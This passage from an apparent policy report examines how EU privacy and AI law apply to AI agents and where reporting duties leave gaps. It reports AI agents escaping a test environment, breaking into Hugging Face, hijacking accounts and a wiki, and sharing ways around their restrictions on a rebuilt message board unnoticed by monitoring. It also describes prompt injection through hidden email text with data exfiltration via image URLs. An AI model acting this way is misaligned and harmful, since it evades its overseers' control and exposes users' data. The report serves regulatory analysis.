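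X had been subject to those rules since 2023 because it was already a large social network when it added a chatbot. The Commission could apply them to ChatGPT only by treating it as a search engine, because it can search the web to answer questions. A chatbot that never searched the web would be much harder to fit into that category, however many people used it.

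## Which risks of AI agents privacy authorities can handle

Most privacy cases since 2023 have concerned chatbots, which use data the provider has collected and what users type in. An agent connected to a user's mailbox can also read years of messages from friends, doctors and colleagues, and may be able to reply to them.

### What agents change for a privacy regulator

A chatbot user chooses what to paste into each conversation, whereas an agent with standing access to mail and files can look through them whenever a task seems to call for it. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) describes how an agent answering one request may consult a user's mail, calendar and documents, read more than it needs, and then store some of it or pass it to an outside service. The note was published jointly by CIANum, a French advisory council on AI, and CNIL, the country's privacy regulator.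 Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the task, so a user who later deletes a sensitive file from a shared folder cannot easily tell whether the agent still holds its contents.

Much of this data concerns people who never signed up to use an agent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission pointed out in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that people who write to somebody with an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. They have not accepted any terms of service and have no account where they could change a setting.

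A single task can also pass through several companies. In the design that CIANum and CNIL describe, a coordinating agent divides the work among specialised agents, such as one that writes code and one that makes payments, and these agents use outside services. Each agent can have its own memory. Anyone who wants to correct a false statement about themselves may struggle to find out which company holds it and which agents have already relied on it.

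Outsiders can also give an agent orders. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can treat the material as instructions. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides commands in a document, web page or email that the agent will read. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of white text on a white background. The user sees an ordinary email, but the agent follows the hidden command when it summarises the message, even if the user clicks on nothing.

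### How the GDPR's main duties apply to agents

The AEPD assigns responsibility by asking what relationship the companies would have if a person did the agent's job. If an agent looks up a shop's opening hours and reveals nothing about the user, the shop has no role under data protection law. If a firm's agent sends customers' letters to another company's language model for translation, the firm is the controller and the model company is its processor, meaning it handles the data on the firm's behalf. A car rental agency that gives the agent an employee's bills is a controller in its own right.

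This method works well when the firm has planned which services its agent will use, but less well when the agent chooses them as it goes along. Article 28 requires a contract between a controller and its processor, so an agent that sends personal data to a service it has just discovered could put the firm in breach. The AEPD is also concerned about agents that accept terms or give consent in someone's name. It recommends a list of approved services, which makes an agent safer but less autonomous.

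Purpose limitation is also difficult to apply to agents. Article 5 requires a company to collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one, but people want a general assistant because they do not know in advance what they will ask of it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that companies may define their purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "helping the user" would rule out almost no use of the data. A provider could instead tie each use of data to a task. The agent could then read a message from a clinic to put an appointment in the calendar, but the provider would need a separate justification for storing the diagnosis to improve shopping advice.

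The AEPD does not think every use of an agent needs an impact assessment under Article 35, but a firm that adds an agent to an activity it has already assessed should review that assessment. A consumer assistant connected to millions of mailboxes would almost certainly need one, because it would handle health and other sensitive data on a large scale. The authority can demand the assessment, and it should be fairly easy to prove that one is missing. Even so, the Irish inquiry into PaLM 2, which concerns the same article, is still open.

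Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An agent that rejects someone's application for a flat would probably fall under it. A landlord might try to avoid the article by having an employee click "approve", but CIANum and CNIL say that human involvement must be real and able to change the outcome. They cite the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Such involvement is difficult when the employee sees only the last of the agent's fifty steps.

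Most of what agents do falls outside Article 22, which covers automated decisions about people. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can do a lot of harm without making a decision about anybody. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed some of the equivalent restrictions on automated decisions, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes.

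On security, which Article 32 covers, the AEPD proposes a minimum standard for agents called the "Rule of 2", adapted from a 2021 rule for web browsers. Without human supervision or other reliable safeguards, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing content that nobody has checked;
- reaching sensitive information;
- acting automatically, for example by sending messages or changing files.

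The AEPD says that organisations should not allow an email assistant to read any incoming message, search the user's private files and also send replies on its own. It treats the rule against combining such abilities as only a starting point, because an agent can follow it and still use inaccurate or excessive data.

### Three cases under the GDPR

How much these duties achieve depends on what goes wrong.

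| | A mailbox goes to an attacker | An agent breaks into another company | Thieves copy a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is personal data involved? | Practically always | Only if the agent reaches some | Only if the model is not anonymous |
| Who is the controller? | The provider, or the employer that deployed the assistant | The victim for its own records, and arguably the agent's operator for what the agent copied | The developer |
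| Which duties matter? | Security, design and breach reporting | The victim's security and reporting, and the operator's legal ground | Security and breach reporting |
| What can an authority do? | Order a redesign, ban the processing or impose a fine | Order the operator to delete the data, or fine it | Order better security or impose a fine |

#### An assistant that sends out a user's mailbox

Suppose a company runs a consumer assistant on its own servers, and an attacker sends a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant collects private messages and sends them to the attacker using a technique that the AEPD describes. The assistant puts the stolen text into the web address of an image, then tries to load that image from the attacker's server.

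The provider decides how the service works, so it would normally be the controller. The user is exempt under Article 2 when using the assistant for purely personal or household purposes, but according to the GDPR's preamble, this exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing the data. If an employer had deployed the assistant for its staff, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. Article 32 applies to both controllers and processors.

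The leak is a personal data breach that the provider would almost certainly have to report. If the provider also has to tell the people affected, that includes the user's correspondents, whom it may have to identify from the stolen messages.

It is harder to say whether the provider broke Article 32, because a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security. CIANum and CNIL accept that no method of filtering out malicious requests is infallible. But that gives a provider good reason to limit what a successful attack can do. An authority could ask why the assistant was able to read a stranger's email, search the whole mailbox and contact an unknown server without asking anyone. The provider would struggle to defend that design under Article 32, or under Article 25, which requires data protection by design.

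The remedies also suit the problem. The authority could order the provider to restrict the assistant's access or make it ask the user before sending anything, and could ban the processing until the provider complied. The user and their correspondents could claim compensation under Article 82. Privacy authorities have handled comparable security failures at airlines and telephone companies for years.

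The same attack is much harder for privacy authorities to deal with when the program runs on the user's own computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs locally and acts on the user's behalf (Krebs on Security, 2026). Its claimed user count had passed three million by April 2026 (Khaleej Times, *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats*, 2026). A developer who only publishes code and never handles anyone's data is neither a controller nor a processor. Article 25 does not bind software makers as such, and someone who uses the agent at home may be exempt. If the agent relies on a model in the cloud, the model's provider has duties over the text it receives but does not set the agent's permissions.

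On 12 February 2026, the Dutch authority warned the public against using OpenClaw and similar agents because of the risk of data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*. A warning may have been the most it could do about private users. But a business that installs OpenClaw is the controller and has to answer for that choice.

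#### An agent that enters another company's systems

Suppose a provider is testing an agent's hacking abilities and the agent escapes and breaks into another company, much as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. If it copies only source code that contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the break-in, however much damage the agent does. If it opens a customer database, the GDPR applies, but the clearest duties fall on the victim. The victim is the controller of its customers' data, so it has to report the breach and may have to explain its own security to the privacy authority.

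The provider's duties depend on whether it is the controller of the data its agent copied. The provider can argue that it never decided to collect anyone's customer list. An authority could answer that the provider chose the agent, its tools and its goal, and is still responsible if it leaves the details to software.

In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice took a broad view of control, holding that a search engine's operator is the controller of the personal data its software gathers, even though the software does not distinguish that data from anything else on the web. But Google meant to gather web pages. An agent that escapes from a test does something its provider tried to prevent, and it is hard to call that the provider's purpose. The argument that the provider is a controller becomes much stronger if the provider finds the data afterwards and keeps it, for example to study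 what happened.

If the provider is a controller, it may well have no legal ground for holding the data. The authority could fine it and order it to delete the data, and the people concerned could claim compensation. But the authority could not easily demand better containment, because Article 32 protects the data that a company processes, and the provider was not processing the victim's data before the escape. The authority might be able to regulate the hacking test's environment indirectly, through the rules on design and impact assessments, if the provider should have foreseen that its agent would encounter personal data.

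An authority could also lack jurisdiction because of where a test takes place. A Californian company does not offer a service to people in Europe by running a test in California. If the company has an Irish subsidiary, the GDPR might apply, but the authority would have to show that the test took place "in the context of the activities" of that subsidiary.

The case would be easier if a customer had sent the agent. For example, a retailer might tell an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent might use a leaked password to get them. The retailer would then be the natural controller of any personal data that came back with the prices, because it set the purpose, even if it did not choose the method.

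#### The theft of a model's weights

If a stolen model fails the EDPB's test for anonymity, as many large models probably would, the theft is a personal data breach and the developer has the usual duties of a controller. It may have to inform the people affected, although it can hardly list everyone whose data the model has memorised. Article 34 allows a public announcement instead when contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

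An authority could fine the developer for weak security and order improvements, but neither would get the weights back.

A developer that has always insisted its model is anonymous also has a reason not to report the theft. If it reports the theft as a personal data breach, it more or less concedes that the model contains personal data, which people could then ask it to erase. The authority can dispute the claim of anonymity, but it first has to find out about the theft.

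Even when the GDPR applies, it is poorly suited to the main danger. Article 32 covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include more than privacy, but those risks have to come from the processing of personal data. If a stolen model can help someone build a weapon, the danger has very little to do with any personal data in its weights. A developer that removed all personal data would have no duty under the GDPR to protect the weights, although the model might be just as dangerous if stolen.

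### What authorities have done about agents

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained the most from companies so far. After several weeks of talks with companies for which it is the lead authority, it issued a statement on 4 December that called training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". Besides the promises not to train on private messages, it obtained commitments from several companies not to train their models on sensitive data, such as health information. Talks on sensitive data were continuing.

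The statement covers only training. It does not address the more basic question of whether an agent may read a non-user's email to answer it, which every mail assistant has to do. The DPC said it would examine other issues with its European counterparts. It also reminded people that they could opt out of AI training, which helps account holders more than the people who write to them.

In November the DPC had intervened over Grok Bot, an agent offered by X. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, X had trained AI models on information the agent had gathered about other people. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice. Gerke's headline, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* ("Irish data protection regulators stop Grok training"),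 makes the request sound like an order.

It is not clear how much data X had used, what will happen to any models it has already trained on that data, or whether X is among the unnamed companies in the December statement. That statement describes companies that had planned to train on private messages, whereas X had apparently already begun to use its agent's data. The DPC dealt with Grok Bot much as it dealt with Grok in 2024, by getting a quick concession without publishing a ruling. Woollacott reports that the DPC expects more cases about agents.

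Other authorities mostly published documents. The ICO published its report on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). The ICO said explicitly that it did not intend the report as guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The AEPD published its 71-page guidance on 18 February. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the AEPD as the first European data protection authority to issue such elaborate guidance on the subject.

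The French note appeared on 20 July, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l'IA et du numérique* calls it exploratory. On 5 August, CNIL added an article on compliance measures, which TrustArc (2026) lists as non-binding. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, studied agents in 2025 as part of its work on emerging technology (EDPS, 2026). Its latest technology review, announced in autumn 2026, covers the protocols that connect AI with other software.

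The EDPB, whose guidance would matter most, had written nothing specifically on agents by July 2026. CIANum and CNIL suggested that it should. That month the EDPB opened a consultation on its guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, and it was working with the Commission on guidelines about how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

The Spanish guidance is the most practical of these documents, but the AEPD wrote it for organisations that use agents and left out the development of language models. A hospital or a bank can learn a good deal from it about permissions, memory and logs. The AEPD also warns organisations not to blame the employee assigned to supervise an agent when the fault was in the agent's design. A small firm that rents an agent from a large provider may have little influence over that design, so the guidance would achieve more if authorities also applied its standards to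 the providers.

### Whether authorities can test an agent's behaviour

An authority cannot learn how an agent behaves from the provider's documents alone. The AEPD explains that the same input can lead to different sequences of actions, because a small change such as a delayed response can alter the agent's whole plan. Mistakes can also build up from one step to the next. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence, and an authority would have to repeat the test many times under realistic conditions.

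Privacy authorities should be able to test for some of these risks themselves. An authority could open an ordinary account, fill a mailbox with invented messages, send it an email with hidden instructions and see what the assistant does. This would take a few skilled people but no special access. No European privacy authority seems to have published such a test of an agent, although the results would be useful even if they didn't lead to a fine.

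Privacy authorities would find it much harder to determine whether an unreleased model can escape from a closed environment. Their power to examine a company's equipment arguably allows them to run tests on it. But the GDPR lacks the detailed procedure for evaluating models that the AI Act gives the Commission. A privacy authority that asked for a model's weights could expect a dispute over whether it needed them to protect personal data.

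There is little evidence on privacy authorities' technical capacity. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reports in *EDPS's Annual Report 2025 highlights record legislative consultations and the AI transition* (2026) that the EDPS has set up an AI Unit and a pilot sandbox. EU institutions use the sandbox to test AI systems under the EDPS's guidance, so it does not give the EDPS access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Supervision by the Data Protection Commission is voluntary, so it does not guarantee access either.

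France may be moving towards more technical work. CNIL planned to devote half of its inspections and enforcement in 2026 to data security after receiving 6,167 breach notifications in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. It is unclear how much of this work concerns agents. The ICO planned workshops with industry to learn what agents can do and how companies reduce the risks. This is a sensible start, but it leaves the regulator partly dependent on the companies for its knowledge.

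Europe's privacy authorities do not seem to publish how many of their staff could test an agent, and their total staff numbers are a poor guide. South Korea's privacy regulator found weaknesses in DeepSeek's development systems, so a privacy regulator can do this kind of work. The European authorities have shown that they understand how agents can fail, but not yet that they can detect a failure in a particular agent.

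### Whether existing powers are enough

The argument for relying on the GDPR is that it already applies to ordinary agents, which can hardly avoid personal data because they read mail, manage calendars and update customer records. The AI Act covers agents too but has no rules specifically for them, as CIANum and CNIL point out. The DPC persuaded several companies to abandon their training plans within weeks.

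Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of data as well as leaks. CIANum and CNIL recount how an agent deleted many work emails belonging to an employee of a large technology company, who had trouble stopping it remotely. That could well count as a breach. Khaleej Times reports that a security company saw agents take a dozen potentially dangerous actions. These included deleting an inbox and sharing personal information, which are both ordinary data protection problems.

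The argument against is that the presence of personal data is a poor measure of how serious a harm is. An agent that shuts down the pumps at a waterworks may never come across anyone's name. If it happens to read the staff list on the way, a privacy authority can act only on that, and any fine or order would have to be based on that infringement. The AEPD acknowledges these limits. It leaves out agents that process no personal data, and when it discusses attacks on an agent's memory, it sets aside effects "not within the competence of data protection".

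The GDPR could also reduce security risks, because the same precautions work against both privacy and security harms. Narrow permissions, human approval for critical actions and a closed environment protect a mailbox, and they would also protect the pumps. If privacy authorities made providers build these controls into popular assistants, the products would become safer for every other purpose. For agents that people can already buy, this may be the most useful thing privacy authorities can do about security. It would help much less with an unreleased model in a laboratory or an agent that only handles a factory's machine data, because the authority may have no personal data on which to base an order.

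## Gaps between the institutions

Privacy authorities do not have to deal with every danger from AI agents if another authority covers the rest and learns of problems in time. At present, neither condition is certain to be met. An agent can break into a company without anyone being required to tell a regulator, and if an authority does find out, it may have no power over the part that went wrong.

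### One break-in under four laws

Suppose that in October 2026 an agent already on sale, built on one of the most capable models, goes beyond the task a customer gave it. It exploits a software flaw at a Belgian parcel company with 400 employees, copies the addresses of 5,000 customers and stops deliveries for a day.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The parcel company | Belgium's data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk |
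| NIS2 | The parcel company, because the directive lists postal and courier services | Belgium's cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the flawed software | A national incident response team and ENISA | 24 hours and 72 hours, as under NIS2 |
| AI Act | The provider of the model | The AI Office | "Without undue delay", or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice |

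Three companies could end up reporting the same break-in to five bodies, but only the model's provider has to tell the AI Office. The parcel company may not know that an agent was responsible, in which case its first reports would describe an unknown intruder. NIS2 also requires a final report about a month later, which must give the likely root cause. That report could be the first to mention an agent, but it would go to the Belgian cybersecurity authority. ENISA receives only anonymised summaries of such incidents every three months.

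The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. It is doubtful whether that term covers an AI agent that exploited the vulnerability only to finish a task. The manufacturer might still have to report under a separate duty on severe incidents.

The model's provider is in the best position to explain what the agent did, but it has to find out first. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this after OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI filed a report, but its spokesperson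 would not say when. The date matters because the duty is to report without undue delay.

It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling by reporting. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the company may have reported more than the law required. In the RubyGems case, it filed no formal report. Providers decide for themselves, at least at first, whether an incident is serious enough to report.

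### Incidents that nobody has to report

Each duty in the table can cease to apply if the facts change slightly. The GDPR does not apply if the agent copies no personal data, and NIS2 usually does not apply if the victim is small or works in an unlisted sector. The Cyber Resilience Act is unlikely to apply if the agent logs in with a stolen password instead of exploiting a flaw. Under the AI Act, the provider can argue that the damage was not serious, or that the research exemption covers a model it has not released. An unreleased agent could therefore use a stolen password to copy technical drawings from a small engineering firm, and possibly nobody would have to report it to any authority.

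Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably fell into this gap, because the model was unreleased and he reads Article 55 as covering only models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch reached the opposite conclusion, so a provider in a similar position could find respectable support for not reporting the incident.

Küsters also recounts a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Copies of the model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board to share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI noticed only after about two months, when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. It reset the board and closed the holes. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

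On this account, OpenAI knew before the July break-in that its containment had failed, but no law clearly required it to tell anyone. A report then might have been more useful than one afterwards, although the AI Office could not yet have ordered OpenAI to do anything.

The agents had also reached outside OpenAI as early as May, when they hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The GDPR is more relevant here because user accounts normally contain personal data. But Hugging Face would have had the clearest duty to report, and its 72 hours would have started only when it learned of the breach.

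In August, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI had in fact told the Commission before it told the public, so the complaint is not quite right. It may well hold for Parliament and the national authorities, since there is no sign that they heard any earlier. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the break-in as "silence".

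Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents during pre-release tests, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service.

Changing the Code would probably be the quickest option, but it would not bind Meta, which has not signed. Guidance also cannot remove an exemption that lawmakers wrote into the Act. If providers had to report every failed safeguard in a laboratory, they could send a small office more reports than it can handle. A duty limited to tests in which a model reaches someone else's systems would avoid most of those reports, though it would not have covered the first message board inside OpenAI.

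OpenAI has proposed that the industry agree on its own standards. According to PYMNTS, it said that companies have no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by their models. In September it promised a disclosure framework within weeks. A voluntary framework could cover harmless incidents like the one on the German wiki, which the law may not cover. But OpenAI would set the threshold for its own disclosures.

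### The plan for a single reporting point

The Commission has concentrated instead on sparing companies from having to report the same incident several times. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let them file all their reports on one platform run by ENISA, which would forward each report to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the plan would affect, and the AI Act is not one of them. The six are the GDPR, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's rules on financial firms' digital resilience, critical infrastructure and electronic identification.

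Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out that the plan does not yet include AI incidents. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of technology companies, supports a single reporting point but wants it to cover the AI Act too, with one template for all reports. It also wants the EU to use the platform that the Cyber Resilience Act already requires instead of building another.

Adding the AI Act to the platform would help the AI Office only if the platform also sent it copies of other companies' reports, because the parcel company would still not have to report to the office. The platform would not create any new duties either. Under NIS2, for example, the plan would leave the triggers, contents and deadlines of reports unchanged, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The parcel company would save some time, but the theft of the engineering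 firm's drawings would still go unreported.

In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the platform for other reasons in a joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that national incident response teams help victims as well as collecting reports, and that companies trust them because they have worked together for years. Most companies operate in only one or a few member states, so they would gain little from an EU platform. The six governments also warned that a store of incident reports from 27 countries would attract attackers. They proposed that ENISA run a website that explains where to report but doesn't collect reports.

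The security objection is serious because early reports can describe weaknesses that a victim has not yet fixed. To address the worry about national authorities, the Commission promised to preserve companies' direct ties with them and to give member states a formal role in designing and overseeing the platform, according to *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026).

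In June the Council took the whole package off its agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The position it agreed in October drops the EU platform. Each member state would have its own entry point, and the EU would provide only an information point, more harmonised rules and provisions for cross-border incidents (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)).

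This is still more than the six governments had asked for. CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain name registries, had opposed an EU platform but supported national ones, and had complained that governments were reducing even those to information points. The Council kept the national entry points. But 27 entry points would be little improvement for a language model provider with users in every member state unless the rules on cross-border incidents let it file one report for all 27.

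The package could also mean that privacy authorities hear about fewer breaches. The Commission proposed that companies report a personal data breach only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Council also wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Fewer trivial reports would free staff for serious cases. But companies might no longer have to report a leak of 5,000 addresses, and the authority could then miss the first sign that an agent had got out of control.

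None of this is law yet, and Parliament could still bring back the EU platform.

### One agent, three companies

Even an incident that everyone reports can be hard to assign to an institution. Suppose a Spanish travel agency uses a booking assistant that a Polish software company built on an American provider's model. Someone hides instructions in an email, and the assistant sends a folder of customers' passport scans to a stranger.

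All three companies may have contributed. The model followed instructions from an outsider, the Polish software let it send files without anyone's approval, and the travel agency gave it access to a folder it did not need.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, can examine the travel agency's decision thoroughly. It may also have jurisdiction over the software company, if that company hosts the assistant and therefore handles the passport scans as a processor. The model's provider may be a processor too. But the authority would struggle to treat a model's general weakness against hidden instructions as a failure to secure these particular scans.

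The AI Office supervises the model, but one leaked folder is not a systemic risk. The office could check whether the provider gave the Polish company the documentation that Article 53 requires on what the model can and cannot do. The Polish market surveillance authority supervises the booking assistant. An ordinary booking assistant is not a high-risk system, so the AI Act requires little more of its maker than to ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements would suit the problem better, but they do not apply yet.

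The most likely result is a fine for the travel agency, which has the least influence over how the assistant works. Even if each authority did its job properly, the dangerous combination of model and software could stay on the market.

Lawmakers closed part of this gap in July 2026 by giving the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own model. Christoph had warned that the extra work would worsen the office's shortage of resources. The change does not cover the Polish company's product, because another company made the model.

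Yicai describes a separate channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about failings in the provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. These complaints could give the office evidence it would not otherwise have, but a small software company may hesitate to report the supplier its whole product depends on.

Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that it is hard to set up a single, clear chain of responsibility for AI, and that the company offering the final product and the company supplying the technology must both be accountable. This principle is reasonable, but the three authorities cannot use it to decide which of them should investigate first.

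### National authorities that are not yet in place

The Polish part of the example also depends on the national authority being ready. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single contact point for the AI Act's market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites. Yicai still used that figure in August, and no newer count seems to be public, so the present number may well be higher. A country without a contact point may also have chosen its authorities but not finished the formalities.

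One way to fill the gap would be to use the privacy authorities, which already exist in every member state. The AI Act gives them a role in some sensitive areas. Article 74 requires member states to have high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections overseen by either the data protection authority or a body with similar independence.

In a 2024 statement, the EDPB encouraged governments to make privacy authorities the market surveillance authorities for certain other high-risk systems, because of their experience in protecting fundamental rights (Financier Worldwide, *GDPR enforcement*, 2026). Denmark's 2025 law includes its data protection authority among three supervisors. Italy's AI law of the same year instead made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority and contact point. It left the Garante, the privacy regulator that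 had done most about language models, with the powers it already had.

One argument for Italy's choice is that a cybersecurity agency is more likely than a privacy authority to know how to test an AI agent. Privacy authorities are also short of capacity. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) said that complaints were becoming more numerous and more complex, partly because of AI, and were straining "already stretched resources". Such an authority might do little to enforce another law unless it also received more staff.

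### What authorities can tell one another

Authorities that each hold part of a case need to be able to combine what they know. For example, the AI Office has asked OpenAI where in the EU its incidents had effects. The Irish DPC, OpenAI's lead privacy authority, could learn from the answer whether the agents had obtained Europeans' personal data.

EU law does provide for some exchanges, including alerts about data breaches under NIS2 and the AI Office's help to national market surveillance authorities. Article 77 of the AI Act also lets privacy authorities and other bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems.

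None of these rules clearly allows the AI Office to give the DPC its file on a general-purpose model. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the GDPR binds privacy authorities' staff to professional secrecy.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining whether a company complies with the GDPR must consult the privacy authorities responsible. The AI Office could hardly ignore that principle if it came across a GDPR question. But a duty to consult does not settle which confidential documents one authority may send to another, or what the recipient may use them for.

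In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission to propose a clear legal basis for regulators in different fields to share information, including confidential information, for enforcement. Its chair, Anu Talus, also spoke of "practical challenges" in working together (quoted in Figueiredo, 2026, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*).

Companies would understandably object. A provider may be open with the AI Office about a failed test because it hopes to agree on a remedy, but it would be more careful if its answers could reach a privacy authority with its own power to impose fines. The DPC's voluntary supervision would face the same problem if the DPC shared information with the AI Office, because companies discuss unreleased products with it on the understanding that the details stay confidential. As a compromise, authorities could share the basic facts of an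 incident, such as what the agent did and whom it affected, while keeping stricter conditions for documents that companies provide voluntarily.

In their joint opinion on the AI Omnibus, the EDPB and the EDPS also asked for the EDPB to become an observer on the AI Board, according to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. Member states use the Board to coordinate how they apply the AI Act. An observer would hear about common problems early but would not gain the right to see case files.

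The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The EDPB was already working on such guidelines in November 2024, when it described them in a letter to the AI Office (DataGuidance, *EDPB publishes reply to AI Office regarding DPA role under AI Act*). In March 2026 an EU official said the two bodies would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June there was still hope of a final version by the end of the year, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December.

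Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, outlined what the guidelines will cover at a conference in Dublin, which Roccia describes in *A view from Brussels*. They will address transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also save companies work by letting them combine the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in one document. Her outline did not include incident reports or the exchange of case files, and guidelines could not in any case create the legal basis that the EDPB wants. The Commission would have to propose legislation for that, which it does not seem to have done.
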